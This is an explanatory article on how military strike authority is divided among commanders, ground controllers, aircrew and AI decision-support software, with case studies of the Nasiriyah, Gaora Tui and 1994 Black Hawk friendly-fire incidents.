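# Who directs a military strike: dividing targeting authority between people and AI-assisted systems

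## Who holds authority in a military strike

A military strike is an attack on a chosen target, usually from the air or from long range, such as a bomb from a jet, a missile from a drone or a volley of rockets. Few strikes are one person's decision. One person finds the target, another decides that forces may attack it, someone else tells the pilot to go ahead, and the pilot releases the weapon. These people may belong to different services or countries and sit hundreds of kilometres apart. Targeting authority is the right to decide that forces may attack something, or to direct or clear the attack. Armed forces divide this authority through doctrine, their standing written guidance, and through the orders for each operation. Where that division has left gaps or overlaps, forces have attacked their own side. Armed forces now also use AI software to find and rank targets, which people used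 to do.

For most of the First World War, hardly anyone on the ground could direct an aircraft once it had taken off. Infantry fired flares or laid out panels to show their position, aircrews dropped written messages, and pilots attacked targets they had been briefed on or happened to find. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the US manual on air attack near friendly troops, since revised, describes this history. Reliable radio later let a person on the ground pick the target and call off the attack, so it began to matter who that person was. NATO and its partners use the manual as a basis for their own procedures, and much the same roles exist across the alliance.

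### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Everyday speech runs these words together. Authority concerns who may decide, responsibility who has a duty, and accountability who must answer afterwards.

Suppose a company commander whose soldiers are taking fire from a farmhouse asks for an air strike. The commander has the authority to order the attack. A controller on the ground, acting with the commander's approval, has the authority to tell the pilot to release the bomb. The pilot has no authority to pick a different farmhouse. But all three have a responsibility to check that no friendly patrol is inside. If the bomb kills members of a friendly patrol, the question of accountability is who must answer for the deaths, to whom, and with what consequences.

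US commanders may delegate authority, but doing so does not absolve them of responsibility. Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a paper by US military trainers on how to set up a joint task force (a force with units from several services), repeats this standing rule. Each delegation therefore adds a person who may make decisions without relieving anyone else of responsibility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff go further and make every participant in close air support responsible for its safety. This is a sensible precaution, but after a mistake, an investigator may find half a dozen people with the same duty and no obvious way to rank them.

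The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines accountability only as the obligation to keep accurate records of property, documents or funds, which is of little help here. The military also uses the term in a wider sense. Joint Staff J7 counts accountability for the success of a mission as part of command.

### Close air support, directed from the ground

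Strikes come about by two main routes. One is close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops and must coordinate with those troops in detail. A target counts as "near" if the attack has to fit in with the troops' own fire and movement, whatever the distance.

The ground commander leads the troops that a strike supports or whose area it falls in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this person the "ultimate authority" for all supporting fire in that area. The ground commander decides which targets come first, what the attack should achieve and when it should happen. The lowest-level ground commander holds this authority unless someone higher up has reserved it.

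In close air support, ground commanders normally authorise the release of weapons through a ground controller, who is certified to control the manoeuvre of attacking aircraft and clear them to release weapons. This power is called terminal attack control, and the controller's formal title is joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) or, in older and some current usage, forward air controller. According to *Counterland Operations* (2020), the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for attacking land forces, the authority to release weapons belongs to the ground commander, who delegates it to controllers. A controller who clears an aircraft is therefore using the commander's authority. The controller has some discretion, for instance over which vehicle in a column to hit, but has to start from the commander's guidance.

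The certificate proves that a controller knows how to clear aircraft to attack, but it gives nobody the right to attack a particular building. Under NATO's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018), trainees must complete at least 12 successful practice controls, six of them with live aircraft. Member countries also agree to accept one another's controllers, so a Danish controller can clear an American jet.

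Other people near the front do work that resembles a controller's. A forward observer can call for artillery fire, describe a target to a pilot or mark it with a laser. But the observer can't clear an aircraft to attack, and NATO expressly treats forward observers as unqualified for terminal attack control. Under American rules, an observer working with a controller can call an abort at any time, as the controller can, so more people have the authority to halt an attack than to start one.

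An airborne controller is a specially trained aviator who does the ground controller's job from another aircraft. Airborne controllers are the one likely exception to the U.S. Air Force rule that ground commanders do not usually delegate release authority to aircrew. An aircraft overhead may instead carry an airborne coordinator, who relays messages and hands arriving aircraft over to a controller. The American abbreviation for this coordinator is TAC(A), but the job does not include terminal attack control, which is abbreviated TAC.

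The air officer, called the air liaison officer in some services, is the aviator on a ground unit's staff who plans and coordinates its air support. The post is mainly advisory. Some air officers are also certified as controllers, and it then matters which role they are speaking in on the radio.

Aircrew recommend the weapon and decide how to fly the attack, within any limits the controller sets. When several aircraft attack together, the crew with the best view may take the tactical lead. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow an aircraft in close air support to be the on-scene commander, however much its crew can see. Aircrew also share the duty to identify friendly troops and civilians before they release a weapon.

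The air operations centre, the air commander's headquarters, allocates aircraft to missions and publishes the air tasking order, the schedule of flights. A smaller centre closer to the troops assigns arriving aircraft to individual controllers and can redirect them in flight where it has delegated authority. The staff at these centres decide how many aircraft, if any, a ground commander gets, but the ground commander chooses the target once the aircraft arrive.

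### Targeting run by a headquarters

The other route starts away from the fighting. *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, defines targeting as "selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response to them". The joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in an operation, sets the priorities. Commanders of the land, air, sea and other components nominate targets. The joint force commander may delegate both the validation of targets and the approval of the priority list, so the person who signs off on a target can rank well below the commander who set the priorities.

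Planners prepare most targets in advance. Others turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, and go through a faster process. In both cases, a commander or delegate known as the target engagement authority must approve the attack on that particular target. How senior that person has to be depends on the operation's orders and often on the expected danger to civilians.

The legal adviser, called a staff judge advocate in American forces, advises the commander and staff on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how troops may use force. The adviser's opinion can carry great weight, but the commander makes the decision.

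When friendly troops are far from the target, the pilot may have much more freedom than in close air support. The U.S. Air Force allows release authority to be delegated to the aircrew in air interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces or supplies before they can reach the battle, because a mistake is less likely to kill friendly troops when none are nearby.

A mission can switch from one set of rules to the other during a single flight. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of aircraft on an interdiction mission for which a hidden special operations team is finding targets. If the enemy discovers the team, the mission can quickly become close air support, with the aircraft now helping the team. Release authority then passes from the cockpit to the commander on the ground, and everyone involved has to realise this at about the same time.

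Strike cells also fall between the two routes. A strike cell is a headquarters team that directs strikes remotely, typically using drone video and reports from troops or allies near the target. The controller, intelligence analysts, a legal adviser and the target engagement authority can all work in the same room. The controller may use much the same radio procedure as a controller in the field, but sees the ground only on a screen.

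### Who commands whom

A ground commander who chooses the target usually does not command the aircraft that attacks it. Armed forces therefore define several command relationships, each giving one commander a different amount of authority over another's forces.

A commander with operational control of a force can organise it, give it tasks and set its objectives. Tactical control is narrower. It lets a commander direct a force's movements within an area so that the force carries out a task it already has. For example, a commander with tactical control of a borrowed battalion can tell it where to go tomorrow but cannot split it up and reassign its parts.

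In practice, tactical control (TACON) regularly causes friction when a higher headquarters has not spelled it out, according to Joint Staff J7, which observes task forces at work. The commander who borrows a unit tends to think of it as theirs for the job, while the commander who lent it may expect to keep deciding its missions and priorities. One task force created its own category, "TACON (+)", which let the borrower assign tasks and positions but not reorganise the unit.

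In a support relationship, a higher commander orders one subordinate, the supporting commander, to help another, the supported commander. Both keep command of their own forces, and the higher commander sets priorities and settles disputes. Air power commonly works this way. The ground commander is entitled to air support, but the aircraft stay under an air commander responsible for the whole theatre, who can send them elsewhere if the need there is greater. Coordinating authority is weaker still, because its holder can require other commanders to consult but cannot make them agree.

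Armed forces prize unity of command, in which a single commander has the authority to direct all the forces working towards a common purpose. If an air attack and an infantry advance are about to collide, a single commander can order one of them to stop. Two commanders would first have to discover the problem and then reach an agreement, and there is little time for either once an aircraft is on its attack run. Joint Staff J7 states a related rule that two commanders may not hold the same command relationship over the same force at the same time.

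In practice, forces acting in the same place may answer to different commanders, an arrangement called split command. Any multinational operation has some split command, because each contingent keeps a national chain of command alongside the multinational one, and governments attach conditions to what their troops may do. It also occurs within one country's forces. Special operations units, aircraft and engineers often work across areas that belong to a particular ground commander, and Joint Staff J7 found that such commanders often feel they lack the necessary authority over those forces. The U.S. Air Force describes a similar difficulty in counterinsurgency, where several supported commanders in one area may each ask for air support while only one of them is responsible for all the fire there.

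The worst result is friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces, which military texts also call fratricide. Weapon malfunctions are sometimes the cause, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff judge that the cause is more often confusion, as when someone misidentifies a target, passes on a wrong location, or loses track of where everyone is. Divided authority increases the number of people who must hear about a change before they can act on it, though it does not have to produce such errors.

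### Where software comes in

An AI decision-support system is software that finds targets, ranks them or matches weapons to them for the people who formally make the decisions. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on.

People who write about these systems distinguish between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". A human in the loop must start or approve each action, while a human on the loop can stop an action that the system has started. The difference is clearest when the person does nothing, through distraction, doubt or lack of time, because the attack then goes ahead only if the human is on the loop.

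The Joint Chiefs of Staff define targeting as selecting targets, putting them in order and matching weapons to them. That also fairly describes what a decision-support system does, even when it only recommends targets, keeps a human in the loop and formally takes no authority from anyone. Doctrine gives commanders the job of setting priorities, but when a commander has time to consider only the top ten entries in a list of several hundred, the software's ranking determines which ten the commander considers.

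Human staffs have always had some of this influence, since an intelligence officer who drafts a target list also shapes what the commander sees. But the officer is in the chain of command. The commander can ask why a building is on the list, the officer has a duty to have checked, and an investigator can question the officer later. Software has no duties and cannot be held accountable. The people who configured it can be, though some of them may be engineers at a private company, outside the chain of command. One of these engineers may have chosen how confident the system must be before it lists a target. That choice affects how many wrong targets reach the commander, and there may be no order authorizing the engineer to make it.

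## How a ground controller clears an air attack

Before a pilot can bomb the farmhouse in the earlier example, the company commander, the controller and the aircrew go through a fixed series of steps, nearly all by radio. The steps below are from American procedure, and NATO's are much the same.

### From the request to the release

The company commander decides whether to ask for aircraft, usually after the controller has advised whether aircraft would work better than mortars or artillery. The controller then radios a request to the air support centre, giving the target, its location, the effect the commander wants and the deadline. The headquarters in between listen in. Any of them may refuse the request or offer artillery instead, but under American procedure their silence counts as consent. The centre then sends an aircraft if it has one to spare.

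On arrival, the crew check in with the controller. They authenticate themselves with a code, list their weapons and sensors, and say how long they can stay. The crew and controller also agree on an abort code, so that an enemy on the same frequency cannot call off the attack. The controller then gives a situation update covering threats to the aircraft, the positions of enemy and friendly troops, and the ground commander's call sign. The crew should read the friendly positions back and plot them.

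Next, the controller announces the type of control, the weapons and the method of attack. Under "bomb on target", the crew must find the target with their own eyes or sensors and aim at it. Under "bomb on coordinate", they aim at a position the controller gives them and need not see the target, so if the coordinates are wrong, they will aim at the wrong place.

The controller next gives the attack briefing, called the 9-line because it has nine lines in a fixed order. Lines 1 to 3 are a starting point, a heading and a distance, which the controller can shorten if the aircraft is already overhead. Lines 4 to 6 are the target's elevation, description and location. Line 7 is the mark, such as smoke or a laser spot. Line 8 is the direction and distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops, and line 9 is the aircraft's route out. The controller then adds any restrictions, most often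 a range of attack headings chosen so that a bomb that falls short or long will miss friendly troops.

The crew must read the critical parts back to the controller. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Close Air Support (CAS)* (2003) required this for the elevation, the target location and any restrictions. Commanders in Afghanistan later added the friendly position, the weapon and the rules of engagement. If the controller hears a wrong digit, the attack stops until the controller and crew agree.

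A correct read-back shows only that the pilot heard the numbers. The controller must still check that the pilot is looking at the right farmhouse, by starting from an obvious landmark, such as a bend in a river, and working down to the building. The pilot answers "contact" on seeing a reference point, "tally" on seeing the target and "captured" once a sensor is tracking it. A careful controller also asks the pilot to describe a detail nobody has mentioned, because a pilot looking at the wrong farm will readily say yes to a leading question.

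The ground commander must approve the attack before the controller can clear it. If friendly troops are so near the target that the weapon might injure them, the attack is "danger close". The commander must then personally accept that risk by giving his or her initials, which the controller passes to the crew.

The pilot then turns towards the target and reports "in", with the direction of the attack. If the aircraft is pointing the right way and nothing has changed on the ground, the controller says "cleared hot". The pilot may not release a weapon without those words. "Continue" only allows the aircraft to keep approaching. The controller can abort at any moment, the crew can break off if something looks wrong, and anyone on the ground who sees a danger can call for a halt. Some guided weapons can be aborted even after launch, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff added guidance on this in 2014.

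### The three types of control

How much the controller personally checks depends on the type of control.

| | What the controller must see | What one clearance covers | Words of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The attacking aircraft and the target, on every attack | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| Type 2 | Not both; may rely on video, an observer or coordinates | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
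| Type 3 | Neither | Several attacks in one engagement, within stated limits | "Cleared to engage" |

Under Type 1, the controller watches the aircraft line up on the farmhouse and can see if it is heading for the wrong one. Under Type 2, the controller may be behind a hill or in a headquarters, and identifies the target from a drone's video or a scout's report. The controller still clears each pass separately, and can stop the attack before any of them.

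Under Type 3, the controller sets limits, such as any vehicle on a certain stretch of road for the next fifteen minutes, and clears the crew to attack within them. The crew decide when to attack, how often, and which vehicle to hit first. The controller remains responsible for the limits and must keep listening, ready to call a halt. Nobody on the ground checks each attack before it happens, so identifying the target falls largely to the aircrew.

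The type of control depends on the ground commander's assessment of risk. The controller recommends a type, and the commander weighs how close friendly troops are, how sure everyone is of their positions, how well the crew can see, and how dangerous it would be to wait. The type is not determined by the weapon or by distance alone. The controller and commander can also change it during a mission.

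Under Type 3 control, the controller needs to get through only once, which is an advantage when the radio is poor. But a poor radio also makes it hard to learn that friendly troops have moved or to stop an attack that has begun.

### Nasiriyah, 23 March 2003

On the fourth day of the American invasion of Iraq, a Marine battalion fought to seize two bridges in the southern city of Nasiriyah. Charlie Company, riding in eleven tracked armoured carriers, crossed the Saddam Canal on the city's northern edge as ordered and came under heavy fire. It had no ground controller of its own. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident*, the company asked for air support, and two Air Force A-10s, jets built to destroy tanks, responded.

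The controller who directed the jets was a Marine captain with Bravo Company, southeast of the bridge. He believed Bravo was the leading company and that anyone north of the canal therefore had to be Iraqi. He could see neither the jets nor their targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*, and he told the pilots there were no friendly troops beyond the canal.

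His immediate commander had cleared him to call in aircraft, according to a Reuters report in the NZ Herald. Marine Corps University's history of the battle says he also tried more than once to confirm that Bravo was in front, but communications were poor, so he ended up asking a nearby officer who knew no more than he did.

He used Type 3 control, clearing the A-10s to attack any target north of the canal, without the approval from higher headquarters that a standing order required. He did not consult the battalion commander, who knew that Charlie Company was there. U.S. Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, concluded that his breach of the order was the direct cause of the incident, although its investigators found no negligence or reckless disregard on his part.

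The order would have protected Charlie Company mainly by requiring the captain to get permission for Type 3 control from someone above his own company. If he had failed to reach anyone, he could not have given Type 3 clearance. Under Type 2 control, he still could not have seen across the canal and might have cleared each pass in the same mistaken belief.

The jets dropped three bombs, which the Marines at first took for Iraqi mortar fire, and then attacked with their 30-millimetre guns. Some of the Marines loaded their wounded into four carriers and drove back south across the bridge. The controller took these carriers for an Iraqi armoured column and cleared the A-10s to attack them too. The pilots later recalled being told not to let the vehicles get across. Each jet destroyed one carrier with a missile. At one point the controller thought he saw American vehicles ahead of him and aborted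 the attacks. Another captain assured him that Bravo was still in the lead, and he cleared the jets again.

Everyone in Charlie Company had the right to call for a halt, but for about a quarter of an hour nobody in the company could get the message to the pilots. An officer shouted "Abort air!" into his radio, according to Salon's *Friendly fire* (2004), and other Marines fired flares, which the pilots may have mistaken for tracer rounds. Higher headquarters had ruled out the flags and orange panels that might have marked the vehicles from the air. A lieutenant found a radio with a ten-foot antenna and reached the battalion's fire support coordinator, who could not reach the controller either. Word apparently went through the regiment's headquarters, and the controller called off the jets a few minutes later.

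Investigators found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. Another Marine controller, who had directed 42 strikes early in the war, disagreed, telling Salon that the pilots had made eight passes in clear daylight without confirming what they were shooting at. A Central Command spokesman replied that the threat of ground fire had kept the jets high until the controller cleared them, and that Air Force rules did not require pilots to confirm a target by eye. Marine Corps University accepts that the altitude made recognition hard, but notes that one pilot had picked out white pickup trucks and still failed to recognise the Marines' distinctive carriers.

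The spokesman may be right about the rules, but the reply reveals a weakness in how Type 3 was used here. The controller could not see the targets and left them to the pilots. The pilots could see them, at least in part, but relied on the controller's assurance that no friendly troops were there. So each side had reason to think the other had identified the targets.

Eighteen Marines died in the fighting that day. Investigators attributed eight deaths to enemy fire and could not determine the cause of the other ten, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). Under the official findings, friendly fire therefore killed at most ten, but some journalists reported that maximum as the actual number. Nine of the eighteen were riding in the back of one carrier, which both Iraqi rockets and American aircraft had hit. Film from the jets' gun cameras might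 have helped, but a bereaved father told the Los Angeles Times that officers had said someone had accidentally recorded over it.

Survivors would probably put the share of friendly fire higher. At least eight Marines testified that they had seen comrades hit during an A-10 attack, and the board had attributed more of the casualties to the aircraft in an earlier set of conclusions. The number of wounded is also uncertain. The U.S. Air Force counts only one Marine conclusively wounded by friendly fire, while Marine Corps University cites a finding that 15 had wounds from friendly and enemy fire combined.

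Marine Corps University concludes that ground forces with serious communications problems should not use Type 3 control, whatever they think their commander wants.

### Gaora Tui, 9 June 2014

Clearing each pass separately does not prevent this kind of mistake either. At Gaora Tui, in Afghanistan's Zabul province, a controller and a bomber crew spent about twenty minutes setting up an attack on six people from their own side. The fullest account is U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014), in which censors blacked out the names and many details.

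A US special forces team and Afghan soldiers had spent the day searching a valley and were waiting at dusk for helicopters. A B-1B, a long-range bomber, circled five miles out to protect them. When one group came under fire in low ground, its leader sent some of his soldiers up a nearby ridge to fight back. The ground commander and the controller were together, more than a kilometre from that group. One soldier's radio had a dead battery and another's had a broken transmit switch. Word of the move went out on the team's internal radio, but the people directing the strike did not pass it on effectively. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the commander later said he had thought the soldiers were still in a ditch at the bottom of the hill.

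The controller first gave the crew a suspected enemy position 500 metres from the friendly group. They found nothing there, but then saw and reported muzzle flashes on the ridge, about 150 metres from the group. The controller told them that only friendly soldiers were marked by infrared strobes, small lights visible through night-vision goggles, so anyone near the flashes without one was an enemy. He asked twice whether the crew could see strobes, and they could not.

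The bomber's crew could not see the strobes, which shone at wavelengths of 0.81 to 0.91 microns. The aircraft's camera pod picked up infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. The pilot also scanned the ground with hand-held goggles, which could detect a strobe at up to 7,000 metres, but the aircraft was more than 8,000 metres away. All four crew members believed that the pod could detect strobes, as did many other aviators, controllers and ground troops. The official manuals did not mention the pod's limit. Twelve days after the strike, the air command sent every aircrew a notice about it.

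The crew reported the flashes, the controller confirmed them, and the crew reported the target "captured". At his request they sent him its coordinates, and he read them back correctly. He and the pilot meant the same ridge. The controller was watching it through an intermittent video feed from the bomber's own camera, so although the exchange looked like a proper target check, he was checking the crew's reports against the crew's own picture. Investigators found that relying on this single source was unreasonable.

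At 20:01 the controller gave the 9-line, which put the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target. The last friendly position he had passed to the crew was about 140 metres southeast of the target. That position was still on the crew's screen, and they had drawn a circle around it to show how far bomb fragments might fly. Six minutes later, a crew member asked whether the friendly troops were still 300 metres to the west. The controller said they were, with their strobes on, and pressed the crew to attack, without anyone pointing out that the position had changed.

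Three passes then failed because the crew began a bomb-on-coordinate attack when the plan was bomb on target, entered wrong data after switching, and on the third pass could not reach the controller for clearance. Another aircraft arrived and relayed messages between them. Meanwhile, the group's leader climbed the ridge to join his soldiers, leaving his strobe behind to mark the lower position. At about 20:21, after the relay aircraft had passed on "cleared hot", two bombs landed on the ridge, killing five American soldiers and one Afghan.

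Investigators could not hear on the recording which type of control the controller had announced. He cleared the aircraft on its final run and saw the ridge only on video, which fits Type 2 control. He and the crew therefore had four passes on which to reconsider, but nobody used them to bring in new information. The phrase "effective fire", meaning fire that hits or pins down troops, sustained the sense of urgency, although U.S. Central Command could not establish whether anyone was still shooting at the soldiers when the bombs fell.

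U.S. Central Command blamed the ground commander, the controller and the crew. The commander had the authority to approve the strike in self-defence and reasonably believed that his troops were under attack, but he focused too much on talking to higher headquarters and did not make sure he knew where his soldiers were. The controller did not independently check the target or the friendly position. The crew did not understand their equipment, sketched the positions by hand instead of entering them in their mapping software, and did not challenge a friendly position that jumped from one side of the target to the other. One participant, whose name was redacted, believed that soldiers could reduce a danger-close distance from 300 metres to 100 by lying flat or taking cover. The investigating general wrote that the key members had "collectively failed" in the fundamentals, according to Air & Space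 Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths*.

The controller had completed all the training that the Air Force and his special operations command required before he deployed. But he had joined this team only two or three days before the operation, and the team had rehearsed little beyond its helicopter pick-up. The Washington Times reported that a special unit had earlier removed him for twice calling in aircraft directly over friendly positions during training. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) now requires controllers to graduate from a formal school, pass an evaluation and keep up regular practice. A controller could meet all of these requirements and still not know how a team he had just joined moves under fire.

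One of the bomber's weapons officers told investigators that he had not questioned the change because crews had "huge faith" in a controller's coordinates and, with such bad communications, he did not want to waste time on queries. His attitude was understandable, but it made the crew a weak check on the controller. A retired A-10 officer, who was campaigning to save the A-10 at the time, told The Washington Times that an A-10 pilot, circling much closer, would have seen two groups of strobes and asked about them. The Air Force's spokesman agreed that an A-10 crew might have seen the strobes at that closer distance.

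### Whether controllers use these procedures too widely

Some airmen think the bigger problem is using all this procedure where it serves no purpose. Major E. Aaron Brady, a US Air Force A-10 pilot, argued this in January 2020 with an example based on a real mission against Islamic State. An aircrew find an enemy convoy 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. A controller hundreds of kilometres away still directs the attack by satellite radio, with a full briefing, Type 2 control and clearance on the final run.

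Brady argues that these procedures exist to keep aircraft from hitting friendly troops and to fit air attacks into the ground commander's plan. Where no friendly troops are at risk, close control of each attack mostly adds delay. It also makes aircrew passive. Unlike an artillery crew, which fires at a position someone else has supplied, a pilot can often find the target unaided. Yet close air support rules require the pilot to report the target to a controller and wait for the controller to assign it back. The delay may not matter much against insurgents, but Brady expects it to do more harm against an army as capable as the American one.

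He traces the habit partly to the fire support coordination line, a line on the map beyond which aircraft can attack with much less input from the ground commander. In practice, people treat every air attack on the near side as close air support, although doctrine does not make the line a border between two sets of attack procedures. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army often drew the line more than 100 kilometres ahead of its troops, and in more recent exercises it has been 30 to 40 kilometres ahead. At either distance, the near side includes a large area where a bomb could hardly hit a friendly soldier.

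He would keep close control near friendly troops and loosen it elsewhere. Commanders could draw a second line nearer to the troops, as the US Marines already do, and let aircrew find and attack targets freely beyond it. They could also issue attack briefings in advance and use Type 3 control, or mark out areas where crews may attack under set restrictions. If the situation on the ground changed, controllers would go back to clearing each attack individually.

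The case for keeping the procedures comes largely from the two inquiries. The controller at Nasiriyah was sure that no friendly troops were north of the canal, and the controller at Gaora Tui told the crew that the nearest were 300 metres away. Under Brady's scheme, commanders would loosen control based on judgements like these. A line on the map protects troops only if everyone knows which side of it they are on, and at Nasiriyah a whole company had crossed the canal without the controller's knowledge.

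This objection is strong at a few hundred metres or a few kilometres and gets weaker with distance. A mistake like the one at Gaora Tui could not plausibly put friendly troops beside a convoy 40 kilometres away. The exception is a small team far ahead of everyone else, such as the hidden special operations team in the Air Force's example, whose position few people may know.

Control also serves a purpose besides preventing friendly fire. A strike may wreck a bridge that the ground commander needs next week, or kill civilians in an area the commander is trying to win over. Brady accepts that the commander must approve strikes for this reason. But a commander can rule out bridges and villages in advance, without a controller clearing every pass. So in the convoy example, the ground commander's say over targets seems worth keeping, while clearing each attack run seems to add little.

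The harder part is changing from one set of rules to the other during a flight. Brady admits that crews and controllers are so used to reactive procedures that they struggle to carry out even a strike they have planned in detail. He wants them to practise the switch on training ranges before they have to make it in a war.

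## How separate controllers come to fire on their own side

At Nasiriyah and Gaora Tui, the people on the ground and the aircrews relied on each other to know where friendly troops were. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) offers a general theory of how such accidents happen. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that nobody and nothing kept the system within safe limits. Investigators often trace a chain of events to a broken part or a careless person and stop there. She argues that this approach misses accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts together still do harm.

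### What a controller needs

In this theory, a controller is any person, organisation or device that steers a process, including generals, pilots and thermostats as well as ground controllers. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* takes four requirements for a controller from Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of self-regulating systems: a goal, a way to act, a model of the situation and feedback about its current state.

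A thermostat's goal is the temperature someone has set, and it acts by switching a heater on or off. Its model consists only of the current temperature and a rule about how the heater changes it. A thermometer provides its feedback. A person's model is a mental picture, which can be far more detailed but also far less accurate. The controller at Nasiriyah had a goal and a way to act, but his model was wrong and he lacked the feedback to correct it.

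A controller with a wrong model can give a dangerous order or fail to give a necessary one. The controller can also give the right order too early or too late, or stop too soon. Well-trained people following their instructions can make all of these errors.

Controllers also work in layers. A general sets limits for the air staff, who set limits for the pilots, and the general and the air staff each need reports from below to know whether people are keeping to their limits. Without accurate reports, a general can believe for years that a safeguard is working when it isn't.

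### Boundary areas, overlap areas and changes that only one side makes

When several controllers share the work, each may have a sound model of its own part and a poor model of the others' parts. Leveson borrows from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat the idea that accidents tend to occur in two kinds of place.

In a boundary area between two controllers' responsibilities, each may assume that the other is in charge. At one steelworks, a signal told transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal broke down, the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. The researcher Faverge linked such trouble to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common boss.

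In an overlap area, two controllers control the same thing, so their decisions can conflict. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over southern Germany. An automatic system in the cockpits gave the pilots instructions for avoiding a collision, but an air traffic controller on the ground gave conflicting ones. One crew followed the automatic system, the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. If both crews had followed the system, or both had followed the controller, the aircraft would have missed each other.

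Leplat also described asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the others do not. Engineers gave the Ariane 5 rocket a different flight path from its predecessor's but kept the old software for part of its guidance system. The software relied on an assumption that no longer held, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

### The Black Hawk shootdown, 14 April 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, American, British, French and Turkish forces protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. Fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, and US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies for the teams on the ground. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, directed the air traffic.

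On the morning of 14 April 1994, two Black Hawks entered the zone, called the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. Half an hour later they took off for Irbil, deep in the zone, with 26 people aboard, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and several Kurds. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters then arrived to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft. The lead pilot's radar detected something flying low and slowly. He reported it to the AWACS, where a controller answered "clean there", meaning the AWACS radar showed nothing. When he reported it again, he heard "hits there", which confirmed a radar contact but did not identify it as friendly.

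The lead pilot's electronic identification checks did not produce a steady friendly reply, so he flew past to look at the helicopters. He was doing more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side of them, and by his own account had three glances of under 1.25 seconds each. He took them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman replied "tally two". The lead pilot understood this as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The fighters shot down both about seven minutes after the first radar contact, killing everyone aboard.

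The sky was clear, and all the equipment except the identification system seems to have worked. When accident investigators had other pilots repeat the fly-past, those pilots could not recognise the Black Hawks either, or see any of the six American flags on each one. The F-15 pilots had trained on photographs, taken from the ground, of Black Hawks without external fuel tanks. These two Black Hawks carried the tanks, which made them look more like Hinds.

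### Two chains of command

An Army headquarters had operational control of the helicopters, the broader form of authority described earlier. The air component, a mostly Air Force headquarters, had operational control of the Air Force's jets and tactical control of everything that flew in the zone, including the helicopters. It therefore had formal authority to direct all the air traffic, but most of the key staff there and at the task force headquarters above it did not think coordinating the helicopters was their job. The two chains of command met only at the general who commanded the whole task force.

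The Army and Air Force units had become even less coordinated since September 1991, when the task force gained aircraft and lost many of its ground troops. Nobody properly updated the operations plan. The person who had kept the two services in touch left, and nobody took over the work. From December 1993, no one from the helicopter unit attended the air component's weekly scheduling meetings.

The general had approved the trip to Irbil the day before. The Army sent the destinations to the task force's joint operations centre, but the centre had no procedure for passing them to the air component. The F-15 pilots' daily orders listed the helicopters but gave their times only "as required" and included no route inside the zone. The timeline that pilots strapped to their knees omitted the helicopters and showed the F-15s as the first aircraft in. A standing order barred anyone from entering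 the zone before fighters had searched it. Army helicopters were officially exempt, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

F-16 squadrons on the same base knew the helicopters' schedule. They often flew low and wanted to avoid collisions, so their staff collected it. The F-15 squadron across the street usually flew high and did not ask. The general flew F-16s, saw the helicopter times at their briefings, and assumed that every squadron had them. Nobody was checking whether the arrangements worked for the other squadrons. He had also ridden in the Black Hawks dozens of times, heard the crews report their positions to the AWACS, and concluded that the AWACS was tracking them. Leveson uses this to show how a commander can receive plenty of feedback and still misunderstand the situation.

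### The missing handover

On the AWACS, an en-route controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and a zone controller handled aircraft inside it. Crews handed fighters over at the border but left helicopters with the en-route controller, because the helicopters usually went only as far as Zakhu and two handovers within a few minutes seemed a waste of effort. So on 14 April, the zone controller never spoke to the Black Hawks, although they were flying through his airspace.

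The en-route controller had spoken to the crew but did not know where they were going. They had reported flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", code names for Zakhu and Irbil. He did not recognise "Lima" or look it up, so he still believed they were near the border. After the shootdown, he found the list of code names in another part of his own aircraft.

When mountains hid the helicopters from radar, the surveillance officer placed a large arrow on the senior director's screen at their last known position. The senior director, who supervised both controllers, did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. About a minute after the F-15s entered the zone, the en-route controller deleted the helicopters' symbol, which was the last reminder on the screens that they were there.

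The surveillance officer testified that she was responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel. Other controllers thought her section tracked unidentified aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported them. The mission crew commander said that nobody had the specific job of watching helicopters in the zone. Leveson gives the confusion over surveillance as an example of an overlap area, where two controllers are responsible for the same function. An overlap can become a gap, as it did here, when each controller leaves the work to the other.

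Two instructors were aboard to help the crew on its first day in the area. One was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to the back to read and nap. Leveson doubts that their presence at the screens would have changed much, because leaving the helicopters with the en-route controller was normal practice.

### Radios and identification codes

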